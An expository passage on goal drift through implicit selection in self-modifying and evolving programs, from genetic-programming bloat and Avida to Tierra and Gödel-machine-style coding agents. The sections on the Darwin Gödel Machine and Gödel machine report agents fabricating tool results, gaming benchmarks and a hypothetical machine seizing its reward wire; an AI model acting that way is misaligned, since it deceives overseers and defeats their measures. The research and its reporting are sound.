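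The table also shows a drawback of parsimony pressure. The program with 40 nodes does the task best, but it now has fewer expected children than the 20-node program, which is half as good. The 10-node program, which had a fitness of 0, now has more expected children than the 30-node program, which had a fitness of 1. Parsimony pressure penalises a node that solves part of the problem as much as one inside an intron. Programs can also score well by being short, so the user still needs the original fitness function to recognise a solution.

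Other methods interfere less with the fitness score. *Lexicographic* parsimony pressure prefers the smaller program only when two have equal fitness. It never ranks a worse program above a better one, but it has little effect where exact ties are rare. The *Tarpeian* method gives a fitness of zero to a random fraction of the larger-than-average programs without running them, which saves time but can discard an excellent program.

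Researchers have also tried deleting introns during a run. This makes programs smaller without changing what they compute, but it can leave the population stuck too early on a mediocre solution. If introns protect working code, this isn't surprising, because the edited programs keep their fitness but are less able to pass it on.

### When a language model writes the changes

In many recent systems, a language model performs crossover and mutation. It reads one or more existing programs with their scores and writes a new version, which the system tests. Because the model can base its changes on what the code does, it might avoid the random damage that makes idle code useful.

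Programs can still grow when a language model evolves them. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model evolve *selection operators*, the pieces of code that choose parents in genetic programming. The system scored each operator by using it in ordinary genetic programming runs that searched for formulas to fit data. Without a control on length, the code in the population grew longer over the generations, and the best score could stagnate as it did. Zhang and colleagues compare this growth to bloat and attribute it to a "complexity bias" in the models. They added a control on length and report that it made the code easier to interpret and the search more effective.

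In *Code Evolution Graphs*, Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) saw a similar tendency on three classes of test problem. Repeated prompting tended to produce more complex code, and the added complexity sometimes made the algorithms perform worse.

Growth was weaker in a larger collection of runs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs from four systems and five language models, each with 100 rounds of changes. In the 59 runs on mathematical problems, the best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numerical constants as the starting program. In the other 62, on programming-contest problems, the starting programs were already large and the median length hardly changed.

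Some of the growth in the mathematics programs may have been useful, since these figures follow the best program as its score improved. The runs were also short. The median number of steps from the starting program to the final best one was six for mathematics and four for the contest problems, whereas Langdon's trees had hundreds of generations to grow. A more common kind of waste was adding back deleted code. About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run.

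Bloat in these systems may also come from the language model itself. Price's equation has a second term, for the difference in size between children and their parents, and a model that tends to write longer code makes that term positive. Suppose every program in the earlier example has exactly one child, so that selection has no effect, and the model makes each child 10 per cent longer than its parent. The mean size still rises from 25 to 27.5. Langdon and Poli's control, in which the system chooses parents at random, would help to separate the two causes. If programs kept growing, the model would be responsible, and changing the prompt might reduce the growth. If growth stopped, selection would be responsible, as in the older systems.

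### Is bloat a form of goal drift?

Bloat involves no score tampering. Langdon's programs couldn't alter the 64 test cases or their recorded results, and the criterion was the same in generation 5,000 as in generation 1. Bloat doesn't exploit a loophole either, because a bloated program that scored 64 solved the multiplexer for every possible input.

Early in the run, programs that solved more cases had the most descendants. After generation 312, nearly every program solved all of them, so a program's long-term success depended largely on whether its children still worked after crossover. *Effective fitness* measures this by adjusting a program's fitness for the damage that crossover and mutation do to its offspring. The fitness function did not reward resistance to change, but programs that resisted change became more common. This is implicit selection, and it fits the definition of goal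 drift if the author wanted more than a correct program.

How much bloat mattered depended on what the author wanted from the program. Someone who needed only a working multiplexer could have stopped the run as soon as one appeared, and bloat would have wasted some computing time. Bloat was a more serious problem for someone who wanted a program that a person could read, or one that would keep improving. As Banzhaf and Bakurov point out, code that makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve. If the task changed, most crossovers in a bloated population would still land in code that did nothing, so the programs would adapt slowly.

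Bloat is therefore a mild form of goal drift, but it is important because it occurred despite the usual safeguards: the score was fixed, accurate and out of the programs' reach. The score measured what each program did, while survival over many generations also depended on what happened to the program's children. A size penalty reduces this gap between score and survival, but it changes the score, and selection may then favor a worse program because it is shorter.

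The direction of the drift depends on details that a programmer might not consider part of the goal. Idle code protects programs when each one receives a single mutation, but not when every instruction can mutate independently. Similarly, genome size in Tierra depended on how Ray allocated processor time. A program that can set its own mutation rate doesn't need thousands of idle nodes to protect its offspring, because lowering the rate has the same effect.

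## What happens when programs control how they are changed?

Langdon's programs had no control over how crossover altered them, so idle code was their main protection against it. Other researchers gave programs some control over the process. In the most limited version, each program carries its own mutation rate, which its offspring inherit. In more ambitious systems, programs write the code that produces their offspring, or rewrite their own way of learning. All of these systems still need a test to decide which changes to keep, and the tests differ in how far into the future they measure a change's effects.

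### Mutation rates that fall too low

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage benefits immediately from mutating less. Suppose two lineages are identical except that mutations ruin 10 per cent of one lineage's offspring and only 1 per cent of the other's. In each generation, the low-mutation lineage grows by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 relative to the other. If they start in equal numbers, the low-mutation lineage is about 117 times as common after 50 generations. The high-mutation lineage might have found a great improvement after 500 generations, but it will probably have died out by then.

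In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured this effect in Avida, where self-copying programs run faster if they perform certain logical functions. Each run began with 3,600 identical organisms, each 100 instructions long, and lasted about 15,000 generations. The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per organism per generation, with 50 runs at each. Final fitness was highest at a rate of about 4.6.

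They then let the rate evolve. At each replication, an organism's rate had a 50 per cent chance of changing slightly. The table gives fitness relative to the first organism, on a scale where each extra point means ten times the fitness:

| Mutation rate | Average final fitness (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.641 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting from 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting from 0.001 | 1.23 |

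The first two rows differ by a factor of about seven billion. Fitness could vary this much because each rewarded function doubled an organism's speed. The populations that started at a rate of 10 fell to the best rate and then kept falling.

Clune and colleagues also ran direct contests between organisms that differed only in mutation rate. Organisms with a rate of zero, which could never improve again, drove those with the best long-term rate extinct in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40 generations. Organisms with less extreme reductions, to rates of 1.0 and 2.154, also won every contest, though they took up to 800 generations.

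Clune and colleagues suspected that the cause was *fitness valleys*, where a population can reach a better design only by passing through worse ones. To test this, they built a much simpler world in which fitness depended on how many of an organism's ten instructions were of a particular kind, and the optimal number changed every 300 generations. The evolved mutation rates were close to the best rate when there was no valley or a narrow one. As the valley widened, the best rate rose while the evolved rate fell far below it. The fall reinforced itself, because a lower rate meant a longer wait for the next improvement, which gave lineages with still lower rates more time to take over.

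However, selection doesn't always favour small changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's study of simulated proteins, in which selection favoured larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. The outcome seems to depend on whether the benefits of variation arrive before its harms eliminate the lineage.

The low rates in Avida are an example of implicit selection. The rewards for logical functions were accurate and did not change, but selection favored organisms with low mutation rates because they left more working offspring in each generation, even though this hurt their descendants' prospects thousands of generations later. Clune and colleagues conclude that on complex problems a high, fixed mutation rate will often do better than one that evolves.

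### Programs that build their own offspring

A mutation rate is a single number, but crossover and mutation are programs, so a system that evolves programs could evolve them too. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, subtitled "The meta-meta-... hook". Some programs would modify the programs that do a task, others would modify those modifiers, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) later described the thesis as the first concrete form of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements also make it better at improving itself.

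Lee Spector, a computer scientist at Hampshire College in Massachusetts, developed *autoconstructive evolution*, in which each program attempts the task and also constructs its own offspring. He designed a programming language called Push for this purpose. Push programs can handle code the same way they handle numbers, so a program can take itself apart, rearrange the pieces and leave the result as its offspring.

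His system Pushpop began with random programs and had no hand-written mutation or crossover. A program produced a possible child for each test case it attempted, and the programs that did best at the task supplied the next generation. *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) explains why such a system must not allow exact copying. If a program that copies itself exactly is reasonably good at the task, all its offspring are equally good, while most of its rivals' offspring are worse. Its copies soon fill the population, and evolution stops because they can only produce more copies. Organisms with a mutation rate of zero had the same advantage in Avida.

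Adding mutations from outside would restore variation, but programs would then not have to produce any themselves. Pushpop instead rejected exact copies and added random programs when there were too few offspring. A program could still get around the rule against copying by changing one trivial thing in its offspring, although such near-copies might do the task perfectly well. The populations that improved contained more distinct kinds of program, and their offspring differed from their parents by more than near-copies would. But Pushpop solved only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2.

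*Towards practical autoconstructive evolution* (Spector, 2010) described a successor called AutoPush, which had many more rules. It barred a program from having offspring if its lineage had not improved enough. It also did so if each generation of the lineage had differed from the last by the same amount, a rule aimed at programs that change their offspring in the same mechanical way every time. AutoPush also rejected any child identical to an ancestor or a possible sibling.

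AutoPush solved a few simple problems, and Spector could follow how its programs' methods of reproduction changed. In a run that found the formula x³ − 2x² − x, an early ancestor made children by putting one random instruction in front of its own code. Six generations later, a descendant divided its code into two parts and put a random instruction in front of each. One of its children solved the problem.

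The 2016 system, AutoDoG, directly tested each new program's ability to vary. Before joining the population, a program had to produce several temporary children, using itself as both parents. The children had to differ from one another and from the program, and their differences from the program could not all be the same size. If the program failed, AutoDoG replaced it with a random one, but only if that one passed the same test. In one successful run, the lineage that solved the task descended from a random replacement added in generation 91.

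The task was to print a text with each space replaced by a line break and to count the remaining characters. AutoDoG solved it in about 5 to 10 per cent of runs, while the best earlier systems with hand-designed variation had succeeded about half the time. Spector (2017) called the approach "harder and less successful" than ordinary genetic programming, though possibly with greater potential.

In AutoDoG, the task score protects the intended goal only as well as the test cases represent it. The rules about copying protect a lineage's ability to keep changing, which the score doesn't measure. But Spector and colleagues concede that a program can satisfy these rules even if its descendants never change how they vary their own offspring.

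### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber also developed a test that judges a change by everything that happens afterwards. The 1994 report *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* presented the approach as a way for a system to develop its own search strategies instead of relying on fixed ones such as random mutation. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997), Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering described the test in full and tried it on several tasks.

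The program has a *policy*, a table of probabilities that determines what it is likely to do next. Some of its actions can change the policy, including the probability of further changes. The program runs continuously and its clock never resets, so time spent on learning counts against it as much as time spent on the task.

Before each change, the system saves the old values on a *stack*, a pile from which it can remove only the top item. From time to time it checks the changes it has made. At the end of each check, it puts a tag on the stack that records the time and the total reward so far, and the next changes go on top of that tag. Let t be the present time and R the total reward. The newest tag records time t₁ and reward R₁, and the tag below it records t₂ and R₂ (both zero if there is no tag below). The changes made since t₁ survive the next check only if

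```
(R − R₁) / (t − t₁)  >  (R − R₂) / (t − t₂)
```

The average reward per unit of time since the newest tag must be higher than the average since the tag below it. If it isn't, the algorithm restores the old values, removes the tag and tests the next one down. It stops when a tag passes or none remain.

Suppose a program has earned 50 units of reward by time 100. It made one change at time 40, when it had earned 10, and another at time 80, when it had earned 42. Each change has its own tag:

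| Period | Reward earned | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Since the change at time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Since the change at time 80 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

The algorithm first tests the change at time 80 and undoes it, because its rate of 0.40 is below 0.67. The change at time 40 survives, because 0.67 is above 0.50. The program earned 0.25 per unit of time before the first change, 0.80 between the two changes and 0.40 after the second, so its earning rate rose after the first change and halved after the second.

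If the program earned nothing more by time 200, the algorithm would undo the surviving change too. The program's average since time 40 would be 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25, and its average since the start would be 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, but the rule requires the first to be higher.

The algorithm gives an early change credit for all later reward, because the change may have made later improvements possible. Selection in Avida did not do this. With this method, however, a useless change can also get credit and survive if it comes shortly before a very good one, or if the task becomes easier by chance, because the average reward after it rises in both cases. Since the program runs only once, the algorithm can't find out what would have happened without the change.

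### What the algorithm kept

In one experiment, the program had to learn five formulas of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. Its seven instructions included addition, subtraction, multiplication and one that raised a chosen probability in its own policy by 15 per cent. It received a reward of 1 for an answer within 0.0001 of the correct value and nothing otherwise. The researchers gradually moved it to harder formulas as its rewards came faster.

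After about 100 million attempts, the program could compute the hardest formula almost perfectly. It subtracted twice to get x + y − z, then squared the result three times. It had changed its own probabilities about 500,000 times, but only about 200 of those changes were still in effect. Early in the run, it began modifying itself much more often, and near the end, when little remained to learn, it did so less often.

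Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of undoing changes, because the gradual increase in difficulty also helped. A maze experiment is more informative because it compared the same learning method with and without the algorithm. The program had to find a growing set of goals and kept what it had learned as the set grew. At their best settings, the version with the algorithm needed 873,000 steps in total and ended with 63 changes in force, while the version without it needed 1.82 million steps and ended with 996.

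The maze also provided a case where undoing changes helped. After the program found the fifth goal, its policy too heavily favored the simplest set of instructions for reaching it, which made the sixth goal harder to find. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid some of the changes, and the program found the sixth goal sooner.

Schmidhuber and colleagues contrast their approach with Lenat's, which needed a person to occasionally define what was interesting. The success-story algorithm doesn't need this, but it selects changes only by measured reward. In the formula experiment, the program had no instruction for altering its reward total or the stack, so it couldn't tamper with its score as H59 did. If it had found a loophole that increased the recorded reward, the algorithm would have treated that change as one of its best and kept it for as long as it continued to raise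 the reward.

Programs could also postpone the next check until several more rewards had arrived, using an instruction that ended a series of self-modifications. This delay can be useful because a good change may take time to produce benefits, but it also leaves a bad change in place for longer. The researchers fixed the delay at five rewards in the formula experiment.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's next design, described in *Gödel Machines*, which he first released in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

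The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own software and what its designer knows about the environment. They also include a *utility function*, which assigns possible outcomes a value, such as the total reward the machine can expect in future. Part of the program works on the task, while another part searches systematically for proofs about possible rewrites.

According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the machine must prove that making a rewrite now has higher utility than continuing to search and perhaps finding a different one later. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of utility now, but the axioms imply that further search would use up 2 units and find a rewrite worth 8. Waiting is then worth 6, so the machine can't prove that it should switch now, and it keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal" because it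 has to beat the alternatives the machine could still find, as well as the current code.

The machine can rewrite its own code, including the proof searcher. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that a rewrite could even destroy the proof searcher, provided the machine had first proved that this was worthwhile. EURISKO could also have disabled its own safeguards, without needing such a proof.

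In principle, the machine could also rewrite its utility function, but it would have to use the old function to justify the new one. Suppose the utility function counts correct forecasts of rain, and a rewrite would make it count fast forecasts instead. This rewrite would normally lower the expected number of correct forecasts, so the machine could not prove that it was useful. This requirement protects against drift in the criterion. The version in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* goes further by making the axioms and the utility function read-only.

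The proof protects the goal the designer wrote down, which may differ from the one the designer intended. If the utility function counts reward signals on a certain wire, and the machine can prove that taking control of the wire would bring more of them, the proof justifies taking control. A mistake in the axioms is just as dangerous, because a valid proof from a false description of the world can justify a harmful rewrite.

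The more immediate problem is finding the proofs. It is very hard to prove that a new tool will help a program, because that depends on how the program uses the tool and what tasks it encounters. The Gödel machine has therefore remained mostly a theoretical standard for later systems.

### Tests in place of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The system improves a *coding agent*, which is a language model combined with ordinary code that gives it instructions and tools. The agent can edit all of that code, but the language model doesn't change.

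The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and overwrite files. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Higher scores improve an agent's chances, and having many children already reduces them.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

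Keeping weaker agents let the system recover from temporary setbacks. The ancestors of its best agent included two that scored below their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. New features included more precise file editing and a procedure for attempting a task several times and choosing the best result. Progress was slower when the original agent wrote all the changes, and also when the system kept only the latest working agent. Both self-modification and the archive of earlier agents therefore seem to have helped.

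The Polyglot result also shows how a limited test can overstate how well the selected program performs. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full set. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, at 14.0 and 14.2 per cent. When a system picks the best of many candidates on a few tasks, the winner is likely to have been lucky or to suit those tasks unusually well.

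Much of the improvement was nevertheless real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had never been tested on Polyglot during the search. When Zhang and colleagues switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent.

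The language model sometimes described using a tool and invented the results, without running the tool. In a separate experiment, the system was set to reduce this behaviour, with less reassuring results. It found some real solutions, but Zhang and colleagues also report a case of "objective hacking", in which an agent improved the measure without solving the underlying problem.

A benchmark therefore protects measured performance, but protects the intended goal only where the two agree. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the problem over generations. They kept the archive and the method of choosing parents outside the agents' control, ran the agents in isolated environments and recorded every change. They also suggest studying an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate or halt the rest,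 similar to the protected layer in EURISKO.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at programming will also be better at improving itself, since both are programming tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found a mismatch between the two. It therefore judges an agent by pooling the results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 50 tasks:

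| | Agent's own successes | Descendants' successes | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A and two descendants | 30 | 25 and 20 | 75 of 150, or 50% |
| Agent B and two descendants | 25 | 30 and 35 | 90 of 150, or 60% |

Agent A programs better than agent B, but B is likely to have better descendants. The programs in Langdon's runs also differed in how well their offspring worked, but selection could act on this only once the difference appeared in later generations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine includes descendants' performance in an agent's score. This corrects for short-sighted selection, but if the benchmark has a loophole, the system will favour agents whose descendants are good at finding it.

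Some related systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and HyperAgents as systems in which the procedure for making modifications is itself editable. Gödel Agent came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and HyperAgents came after it. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task.

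### Letting the judge improve as well

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. Some tasks have no benchmark. Whether a scientific paper is good, for instance, is hard to test in the way one can test whether a program works. A fixed AI reviewer could score papers, but agents might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

Replacing the judge is the riskiest kind of self-modification for goal drift, because it can change the criterion itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine limits the risk by dividing the search into periods. Within each period, the same reviewer judges all the papers. Meanwhile, the system tests rival reviewers on a fixed collection of papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it scores better on that collection. The system then erases the scores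 that depended on the old reviewer, so it never mixes results from two standards.

The fixed collection gives a self-modifying program an outside copy of the criterion, which it would otherwise lack. The system can only estimate how good each reviewer is, so it can still replace a reviewer with a worse one. If its estimates can be wrong by one percentage point, a reviewer that is right 80 per cent of the time might appear to score 79, and a rival that is right 78.5 per cent of the time might appear to score 79.5 and replace it. Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can be worse than the old reviewer by at most twice the estimation error, or two points in this example.

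On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. Its best agent solved 82.1 per cent of tasks it had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0 per cent for a similar system with fixed evaluators. This is good evidence that a changing evaluator can help, because the benchmark's own tests measured the final result.

Reviewers in the paper-writing experiments tended to be too lenient towards AI-written papers. To correct this, the system collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. It eventually found a reviewer that was equally strict with human and machine work. The researchers had to choose this second criterion because accuracy on the original collection had not been enough to remove the bias.

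There was no fixed standard for judging the papers. A separate panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the evolved writers' papers and 21.8 per cent of the baseline's. These reviewers did not evolve during the search, which makes the improvement more credible, but they may share weaknesses with the reviewers that guided the search. Human experts would have to read the papers to find out whether the writers had become better at science or only at satisfying AI reviewers.

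## What evolved when nothing was rewarded but copying?

Most self-modifying systems keep or discard changes based on a benchmark, a reviewer's judgment or a running total of reward. A separate line of experiments, which began in 1953, used no such test. Whatever left the most copies became common, and the researchers observed what evolved.

### Number organisms and fighting programs

Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, ran the first of these experiments on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. George Dyson, in *Barricelli’s Universe*, dates the start to 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953 and writes that the starting numbers came from a shuffled deck of cards.

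Barricelli's world was a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. Every generation produced a new row. A number moved as many squares as its value, to the right if it was positive and to the left if it was negative. If it landed directly below a different number in the old row, it also made a second copy of itself, and the other number set how far away the copy went. In this example the 3 lands below the 1, so a second 3 appears one square to the right of where the first began:

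```
square        1   2   3   4   5
old row       3   .   .   1   .
new row       .   3   .   3   1
```

A number could therefore multiply only when different numbers were present. Barricelli wanted this restriction because, as he argues in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), single numbers that mutate and compete will never become anything more complex than numbers. He hoped that groups of numbers would become more complex, and groups that reproduced as a unit did form.

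Parasites formed too. In a small example that Barricelli started by tossing coins, one group of five numbers lost all five one by one when it was alone. Next to a group made of 1 and −1, it reproduced normally and the other group slowly disappeared. Barricelli found that parasites were very common and often ended a run by destroying their hosts and then dying out themselves. Another problem in his larger Princeton runs, which had rows of 512 numbers and lasted more than 5,000 generations, was that a single simple group would fill the whole row within a few hundred generations. After that nothing changed, because mutations happened only where different numbers collided.

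In Core War, a game that appeared in 1984, people write the competing programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction each. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, for example with an instruction that halts any program that runs it. The last warrior running wins, and some warriors copy themselves around the memory to be harder to destroy.

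In 1990, Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues described a similar evolving world called Coreworld. According to *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), programs there used up a local supply of energy with every instruction they ran, and self-copiers only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a larger program that could copy itself, it didn't spread, and mutations during copying eventually destroyed it.

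### How Tierra worked

Ray saw two obstacles to evolution in programs like these. Nearly every random change to ordinary machine code breaks it, and programs that share a memory tend to overwrite one another. He designed Tierra to avoid both.

Tierra is a simulated computer, so its organisms are only data to the real machine and can't spread to other computers. Its language has 32 instructions. Ray put the total for Core War's language at around 10¹¹, because most of its about ten basic instructions can be combined with many different addresses and numbers. A random change is more likely to produce something that still works when the language is small.

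Tierra also lets programs use *templates* to specify where to jump, whereas an ordinary jump instruction gives an exact address. Two of Tierra's 32 instructions do nothing, and programs use short runs of them as labels. If we write these two as 0 and 1, a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, the same pattern with every 0 and 1 swapped. The search runs in both directions from the jump, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions, and it doesn't stop at the edge of the program.

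Ray's first organism, the ancestor, had a label at its start (1111), one at its end (1110) and one on its copy procedure (1100). It calculated its length from the addresses of the first two labels and used the third to call the copy procedure. Each copy ran on its own simulated processor. The first copy took 839 steps to make. After about 400,000 steps in total, some 375 organisms filled the memory.

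The organisms took turns running, each for a small number of instructions called a *time slice*. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, a procedure called the reaper began to remove organisms from the top of a queue. Newborns joined the queue at the bottom. An organism moved up when it made errors and down when it succeeded at two difficult instructions. The reaper freed an organism's memory but left its code there until something overwrote it.

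Tierra flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about one in 12 to 31 of the ancestor's offspring had a copying error. It also flipped a bit somewhere in memory about once every 10,000 instructions run. It occasionally carried out an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by adding 2 instead of 1.

To stop organisms from destroying one another, Tierra let each write only to its own block and to the block it had reserved for its offspring. But an organism could read and run any other organism's code.

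### One flipped bit

The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Ray traces one of them to a single bit. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third part of the label on its copy procedure. If its lowest bit flips, the 0 becomes a 1, and the label 1100 turns into 1110, which marks the end of the program:

```
ancestor    1111  measure, reproduce  1100  copy  1110    80 instructions
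mutant      1111  measure, reproduce  1110  copy  1110    80 instructions
offspring   1111  measure, reproduce  1110                45 instructions
```

When the mutant measures itself, it reaches the false end label first and gets a length of 45. Its offspring therefore consists of only the first 45 instructions. The offspring can measure itself, reserve memory and set a copy running, but it lacks the procedure that does the copying.

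The parasite could not reproduce if it were alone in memory. When it calls for the label 1100, which its own code lacks, the search continues into the surrounding memory. If an ancestor is within range, the parasite's processor jumps into the ancestor's copy procedure and runs it. That procedure copies whatever block the processor's registers (its small internal stores) point to, which in this case is the parasite. Control then returns to the parasite, which has a new offspring of 45 instructions.

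The parasite did not harm the ancestor directly, because it used its own processor time and left the borrowed code intact. It had little more than half as much code to copy as the ancestor, which gave it an advantage wherever Ray's settings favoured small programs. But as ancestors became scarce, more parasites had no copy procedure within range. Their calls failed, and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The ancestors then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do.

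Parasites could also preserve diversity. Ray started one run with 20 sizes of host and no mutation. After about 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

### Resistance, theft and cooperation

Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray put a single parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. The same parasite persisted indefinitely between two ancestors. These tests confirmed the resistance, but Ray did not identify the instructions responsible.

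A parasite of 51 instructions later got past this defence. It differed from the original parasite in one place, where seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced instruction 39. It and the resistant host settled into a stable cycle. Ray tested 14 other parasites of the same length, and none could invade. He couldn't say how the seven instructions defeated the resistance. Parasites often moved pieces of code between organisms, though, probably because they ran dead and half-built programs as readily as living ones.

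Ray worked out how a host called a *hyper-parasite* exploited the parasites that used its code. It had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. The ancestor's copy procedure ends by returning control to whatever called it. The hyper-parasite's procedure instead jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code, so a parasite that calls it never gets its processor back. The hyper-parasite also measures itself again after every reproduction. When the parasite's processor runs that code, it replaces the parasite's location and length in its registers with the hyper-parasite's, and from then on it makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

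Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left the memory full of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then took over, and these could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, each one jumped to a label that these programs carried at the end of their code instead of the beginning. This worked only if a similar program lay just before it in memory, because the jump then landed at the end of that neighbour and the processor ran on into the start of the program that had jumped.

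Ray thinks this cooperation spread because it let programs be smaller. The new programs had labels of three instructions instead of four, which left only eight possible labels. The programs could use some labels for two purposes because they caught one another's jumps.

The handover between neighbours was easy to exploit. A cheat of only 27 instructions, lying between two cooperating programs, caught the processor as it passed. It loaded its own location and length into the registers, then sent the processor to a point in the next program just after the self-measurement, so that program copied the cheat instead of itself. Evolving from the ancestor to the cheat took about a billion instructions, or less than a day on the larger computers that Ray used.

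### How the settings steered size

Ray made each organism's slice of processor time proportional to its size raised to a power he chose. An organism of 80 instructions needs twice as much processor time to reproduce as one of 40 that copies equally efficiently. With a power of 0, both get the same time, and the smaller has twice as many offspring. With a power of 1, the larger gets twice as much time, and they reproduce at the same rate. With a power of 2, the larger gets four times as much time and has twice as many offspring.

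When the rule favoured small programs, parasites multiplied and code shrank. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports self-copiers of 22 instructions that reproduced in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. Other runs, which differed only in their random numbers, stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. When the rule favoured large programs, they usually grew steadily and levelled off in the upper hundreds. In one run they kept growing past 23,000 instructions, a size at which a memory of the usual size would have held only two of them.

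The longest experiments in Ray's first paper used the neutral setting. Programs stayed close to the ancestor's size for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions executed. Then, within another one or two million, communities of programs about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them.

Two communities died out after long runs, and Ray suggests that the genomes had "melted". In both, the most common organism size had just risen from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged. At that rate, an organism of 80 instructions usually copies itself perfectly, but one of 1,000 instructions makes between 0.4 and 1 copying errors per offspring on average, plus other kinds of mutation. In one of the communities, the last few organisms that could reproduce had only sterile offspring.

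In Avida, evolving mutation rates had fallen too low for long-term improvement. Tierra's organisms could not change their mutation rate, and in these two communities they grew too large for it. The safe range of rates could be narrow. Ray compared eight rates and found that programs shrank fastest when mutations affected one organism in four per generation. At the next rate up, one in two, communities often died.

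Organisms could also exploit the rule for sharing processor time. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray found one that received double its share. It could have done this by reserving twice as much memory as its code needed, because Tierra counted the reserved block as the organism's size. The same organism copied three instructions on each pass through its copy loop instead of one, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. This saved some of the checking between passes and cut the number of steps per copied instruction from ten to six.

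### Did anything drift?

Nothing drifted if copying is the only measure. Organisms that left more copies became more common at both the start and the end of every run. No organism could change this criterion, because it followed from the limits on memory and processor time. The parasites also succeeded by producing real offspring, not through a false record like the one that raised the Worth of EURISKO's credit-taking rule.

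At first, an organism's success at getting copied depended on how quickly and reliably it ran its own code. Once there were parasites, it also depended on resisting them, and later on exploiting them. Ray describes this as organisms inventing their own fitness functions. That slightly overstates it, because success still meant getting copied, although the traits that helped changed as an organism's neighbours changed.

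Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that such devices would not be useful for our purposes because their criteria might diverge from ours.

A stricter standard is whether a descendant can still copy itself without help, as Ray designed the ancestor to do. A descendant meets this standard if it reproduces when placed in an otherwise empty memory. The resistant host and the hyper-parasite pass, the two parasites and the cheat fail, and the cooperating programs pass only as a group. Selection required only that an organism be copied, whether by its own code or another's. For a programmer who needed self-sufficient programs, losing that ability would be goal drift through implicit selection, and it would begin within the first few million instructions.

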